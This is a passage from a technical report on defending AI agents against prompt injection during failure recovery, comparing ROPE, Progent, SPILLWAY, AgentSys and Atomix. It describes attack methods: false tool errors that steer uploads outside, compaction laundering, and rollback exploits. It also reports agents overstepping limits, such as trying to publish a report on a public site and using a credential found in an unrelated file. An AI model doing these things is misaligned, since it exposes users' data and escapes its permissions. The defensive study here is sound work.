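Other rules fix a value in advance or, as with the wording of an email, leave it free. While the agent works, ordinary software checks every action that changes something, without using a model. It allows the action only if each sensitive value satisfies its rule. The value must match as a whole, so a trusted text that mentions "notevil.com" does not permit "evil.com".

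Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches a field protected by a source rule. They also prove that rewording an injection can't change whether the check accepts a given value. Both results depend on correct identity checks and a complete list of sensitive fields. They do not cover free values, and an injection may still lead the agent to choose the wrong permitted value.

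When there was no attack, ROPE completed 22 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 28 for the undefended agent and 11 for DRIFT. Only 0.3% of attacks against ROPE succeeded. Recovery often needs outside guidance like the instructions in one task, where the user asked the agent to update some code by following an email from John. DRIFT refused John's first step because it was not in the plan, while ROPE let the agent take it and checked the values.

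Fixed rules have held up better than judgements by a model in tests with attacks designed for a particular defence. Li and colleagues tried two such attacks on DRIFT themselves, and the attack success rate rose by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues later used *AutoDojo*, software that repeatedly rewrites an injection according to what works. The attack success rate against DRIFT then rose from 3.2% to 7.4% on GPT-4o-mini, from 2.6% to 5.4% on Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 7.1% to 28.5% on Qwen3-235B, while the rate against ROPE hardly changed.

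ROPE shares two authors with DRIFT, and they had little reason to make DRIFT look bad. DRIFT may be even weaker than these figures suggest. *AutoDojo* compared its method with four earlier adaptive attacks and found it the strongest against every defence except DRIFT. Ma and colleagues did not test VIGIL, whose checks also rely on a model's judgement, so its resistance to such attacks remains unknown.

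ActGuard and ROPE both assume that every tool is honest, so their results apply when an honest tool passes on an outsider's text, as with the error that quoted the supplier's header, but not to SIREN's malicious file reader. ROPE's rule might still block the payment in that example, because the attacker's account appears nowhere in the user's request or records. But ROPE also treats the contents of an ordinary file as untrusted, even when the user names the file. If the supplier's real account number appeared only on the invoice, a payment rule that required a trusted source would block the genuine payment too.

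## Limiting permissions, restarting cleanly and undoing actions

Any check on a revised plan will sometimes approve a bad one, and the harm then depends on what the agent can do. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. A fixed rule against sending data to places outside the original task could also have blocked it, without judging the plan.

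A retry should not gain new access. The agent may use only the recipients, credentials, tools and data that the task already had, and anything more needs approval from outside the recovery loop. An evaluator inside the loop can't give that approval, because it may have read the same false error as the agent.

### Permissions that only shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces a rule of this kind in code. A policy lists the tool calls the agent may make, with conditions on their arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

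Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, the software tests whether:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If P′ allows nothing new, it takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An attacker who misleads the model can make it request more access, but the request can't take effect without approval.

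The test shows that access would grow but doesn't determine whether it should. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. In the email, Alice asks for a summary on Slack, so the agent legitimately needs more tools. Another email then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both requests for access start with text in an email, and the approver has to decide which one is legitimate.

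On GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the figures do not measure the effect of the approval rule. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, though tasks with more failures would probably need more of them.

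Progent performed less well in other researchers' tests with weaker models. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, measured an attack success rate of 7.2% for Progent on GPT-4o-mini. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, had each agent's own model write the policy. Some attacks succeeded in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task suite, with an average success rate of 3.1%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The approval rule prevents this only if the approver sometimes refuses.

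A refusal can also start another round of recovery. By default, Progent tells the agent why it blocked a call and suggests trying other tools. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. A refusal should therefore cover an outcome, such as sending a file outside the company, not just one command that would produce it.

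SPILLWAY, the design by Lim and colleagues, does not need a model to write a policy for each task. It allows a recipient if the user named it or a tool returned it in an identity field, such as an email's sender or a payment's account. Tools usually keep these fields separate from free text such as the email's body. An address that appears only in the text of an error message does not qualify. Fixed rules and a second model can make some exceptions, but that model can't restore a recipient found in text that SPILLWAY has removed as a suspected injection.

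None of the standard attacks reached the attacker's target in any of the 12 combinations. When not under attack, the defended agents completed 52% of tasks, compared with 54% for undefended agents. The filter that removes injections has a rule for this benchmark's own attack template, which makes the test easier. However, the recipient check also stopped every attack on the one model where Lim and colleagues tested it without the filter. Attacks written by software trained to produce injections succeeded 0.6% of the time.

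The design assumes that no tool is malicious, since a malicious one could put the attacker's address in an identity field. As with CaMeL, false prices could still reach the manager.

These systems limit access during a task, but the access an agent starts with also matters. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however it reasons. That holds only if the agent can't find the credential elsewhere. The PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file.

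Too little access also causes problems. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses an operating-system kernel to limit the agent to the functions its task needs. For the tests, the researchers took the list from the benchmark's reference solutions. Real tasks have no reference solutions, and a list written for the expected steps might leave out a tool the agent needs only when something goes wrong, such as a converter for a file that won't open.

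### Restarting from a clean context

Permission limits leave the attacker's text in the agent's context, where it can influence every later step. A clean restart removes that text and tries again. AgentSys does this one tool result at a time:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and fills in those fields. The main agent never sees the rest.
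3. If the worker tries to do something with outside effects, such as sending a message, a third model compares the action with the user's request. That model doesn't see the tool's output.
4. If it refuses, another model deletes anything in the output that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again with the cleaned text and the same list of fields.
5. When the worker has used up its retry budget, it returns an error from a fixed list.

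Wen and colleagues tested versions of the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| No separate workers | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| A refusal ends the subtask, with no restart | 1.5% | 57.7% |
| Every output cleaned, with no check on actions | 0.2% | 50.9% |
| Separate workers only | 2.2% | 56.1% |

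Most of the security came from keeping tool output away from the main agent. The checking model sometimes refuses legitimate actions, so the restart mainly helped with ordinary work, raising the completion rate by nearly seven points. Cleaning every output stopped slightly more attacks but also removed information the agent needed.

Attacker text can still get through in a field that accepts free text. The main agent's software checks only that the worker's reply is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), not that its contents are true. A field called "reason for failure" could therefore carry a false diagnosis to the planner. Having the worker choose from a fixed list, like Kaer's list of causes, would be safer.

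The agent's own reasoning can also carry an attack. *CausalArmor* (2026) finds that cleaning the source is often insufficient if the agent has already adopted the malicious instruction in its reasoning, so its defense also hides the earlier reasoning. For the price file, a clean restart should therefore discard the error text, the supplier's note, and the agent's diagnosis and plan. It should keep the user's exact request, the permissions, and the software's own log of completed actions. Without the log, the agent might send the summary twice. Even after a clean restart, the agent may have to read the same note again.

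Restarting from a summary carries more risk. Long-running agents have to summarise their context when it fills up. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine coding tools. Five merge the conversation into plain text before summarising it, which loses the reliable record of who wrote what. In those five, planted text appeared in the summary as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of tests. This never happened in the other four, which kept that record.

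In tests with a full context, agents acted on the false instruction about 20% to 40% of the time. But restarting from a summary that wrongly attributes the instruction to the user would bring the attack back with more authority than it had before. Comparing the summary with what the user had written caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Keeping authorship separate is the better fix because it prevents the false attribution.

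A summary can also omit a rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but cannot recover a rule that existed only in the context. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), an attacker can encourage such omissions. The software should therefore copy the user's request and rules word for word into each new context, and enforce permissions separately so that they hold even if the agent loses the rules.

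### Rolling back without repeating a payment

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, and roll back to one after a failure. A rollback may restore the conversation, the files or both, but it can't undo a sent email or a completed payment. If the restored record shows that the payment hasn't been made, the agent may pay again.

Banks and other services use idempotency keys to avoid repeating an action. The caller attaches a unique key to each request, and if the same key arrives twice, the service returns the original result. This works only if the caller reuses the key when it retries a request, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent may create a new one instead. In the tests, an agent paid Bob $500, and a confirmation service that Bob controlled then made the agent crash. After the rollback, the model wrote a new key, so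 the bank treated the request as a new payment and Bob received $1,000 in total. This happened in all ten trials with a rollback and in none of the ten without one. The tests used a simulated bank and one model, Qwen3-32B.

The remedy is for the software to control the key:

1. The user approves a payment of $500 to a supplier. The software creates a key for that approval and saves it with the amount and the payee, in a place that a rollback does not affect.
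2. The payment tool sends the request with the key. The bank pays, but the connection fails before its reply arrives.
3. The agent rolls back to a point before the payment and tries to pay again.
4. The software attaches the saved key, whatever key the model has written.
5. The bank recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.

If the agent asks for a different amount or payee, the software should require a new approval. The method also needs a bank that supports keys and stores them long enough.

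Recovery can fail whether software makes a payment before or after recording it. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record of it. When the software acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. These rates apply to failures at the worst possible moment, not to ordinary crashes. A saved key avoids both errors by letting the software safely resend a request when it is unsure whether the action happened.

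Rollback can also let an agent reuse an approval. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets approval to delete one customer's data, rolls the agent back, and uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. This worked in both trials when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

An agent can similarly rely on an old security check after the files it covered have changed. Suppose an agent removes malware from a project and the project passes a scan. If a rollback then restores the infected files but not the agent's earlier memory, the agent may release them as safe. Wu and colleagues studied 1,735 runs on five checkpoint systems. In 67% of runs, some internal state did not match the checkpoint after a rollback. The one system that saved files and memory together had no such cases.

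Those figures measure unreliable recovery more than successful attacks, because the researchers counted any difference that could change the task's outcome. They did build attacks from 30 of the cases, assuming the agent had installed malicious instructions, and all 30 worked. Actions that were no longer on record after a rollback were a problem in only 2.3% of runs, but few of the tasks used outside services. There is still little research on the subject. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* surveyed, only 27 offered any way to roll back.

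### Undoing an action or holding it back

Software can follow an unwanted action with a compensating action, such as a refund for a duplicate payment. This is less complete than a rollback, because the supplier may refuse to return the money and the manager will still remember the first email after receiving a correction.

A false error could influence the choice of compensating action. If a malicious tool reports that a payment went to the wrong account, the agent might cancel a correct payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find both the compensating action and the details it needs. Developers can reduce the risk by deciding in advance how to reverse each tool's actions, and by having the software check the bank's own record before it reverses a payment.

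When nothing can reverse an action, the software can delay it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of steps as a transaction, so that, where possible, either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email until the other steps have succeeded. If any step fails, it discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with the latest.

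In tests where each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps finished 16, and no other method finished more than two. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints was in handling actions that nobody can undo. In a separate test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

This protection depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. If they mark email as reversible, it goes out immediately. Atomix also does not check a message's content, so it would release an attacker's email if every step succeeded. *Cordon* (2026) adds a check before release of where the information came from and whether the agent had authority to send it. Holding actions back works less well when the agent needs the outcome to continue, such as when it needs a supplier to answer a question.

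### A recovery policy for the price file

In the price-file example, the user asked for a summary of one file, sent to one manager. The table sets limits on any recovery in that task. It follows a pattern in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), in which software sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person.

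| | Recovery may do freely | Needs the user's approval | Recovery may never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reopen the file; read the supplier's note beside it | Read another folder | Search for passwords or access tokens |
| Tools | Use an approved converter that has no network access | Install another converter | Run a program from the supplier's folder |
| Credentials | Renew the current login | Use a new read-only login for the folder | Use a credential issued for another purpose |
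| Recipients | Send to the manager | Add someone from the company directory or contact list | Send to an address found only in an error or note |
| Files | Write a temporary copy | Save a converted copy in the shared folder | Change or delete the original |
| Sending | Resend the same summary with the same key | Send a correction | Send a second copy under a new key |
| Controls | Rewrite the remaining steps | – | Change the user's request, the permissions or the action log |

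The last column limits recovery, not the user, who can always start a new task with different permissions.

Suppose a malicious file-reading tool returns a false error with instructions to convert the file by uploading it to an outside site. The software blocks the upload without human review because the site's address appears only in the error. The agent can then try the approved converter.

If the error recommends installing a new converter instead, the user has to decide. This is the weakest part of the policy because the request looks sensible when the file has failed to open, and a user in a hurry may allow it. The software can help by showing where the converter comes from and what it could access, based on the proposed call rather than the agent's explanation.

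The policy also can't stop the tool from returning a false price as though it had read the file.

Suppose the shared folder is offline for an hour. The agent can wait and retry within its limits, but it can't look for another login or copy the file from somewhere else. It can ask the user whether to wait or to request a copy from the supplier, whose address is in the company's contacts. If the user is away, the summary arrives late. If the mail service fails, the agent can resend the summary safely, provided the mail tool tracks keys. In an ordinary outage, the policy therefore causes little harm beyond delay.

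### Too many requests to read

A user can easily supervise one summary. But if the same user has 30 agents reading files from that folder, and each asks about another login, another folder and a message to the supplier, an hour-long outage produces 90 requests. Nearly all are harmless, but a malicious one would look much the same.

Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time overall: about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. At the later rate, a malicious request near the end of the 90 requests would nearly always succeed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing such requests with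 its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People were more cautious in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Those who decided on each action as it came up approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Rules that users wrote beforehand blocked 25 percentage points fewer of these actions than case-by-case decisions did, but this comes from an early sample of 94 people, with only 16 in the group that wrote rules. Developers or employers may therefore be better placed to write a table like the one above.

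Approval requests also fail when people can't understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the software approved actions automatically, often because users were tired of requests, and in 31, the request did not make the action's effect clear.

During the outage, the software could send one request instead of 90, telling the user that the folder is offline and asking whether to wait or contact the supplier. Users may also consider a larger decision more carefully. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans they reviewed but only 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the rejected plans were probably unsatisfactory rather than unsafe.

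With a single request, one careless approval would also apply to all 30 tasks. The request should therefore never cover anything in the table's last column, and any access it grants should expire when the folder comes back. If nobody answers, the agents should keep waiting. An attacker who runs a service can cause an outage on purpose, and if silence counted as approval, that attacker could gain access by making people too busy to reply.
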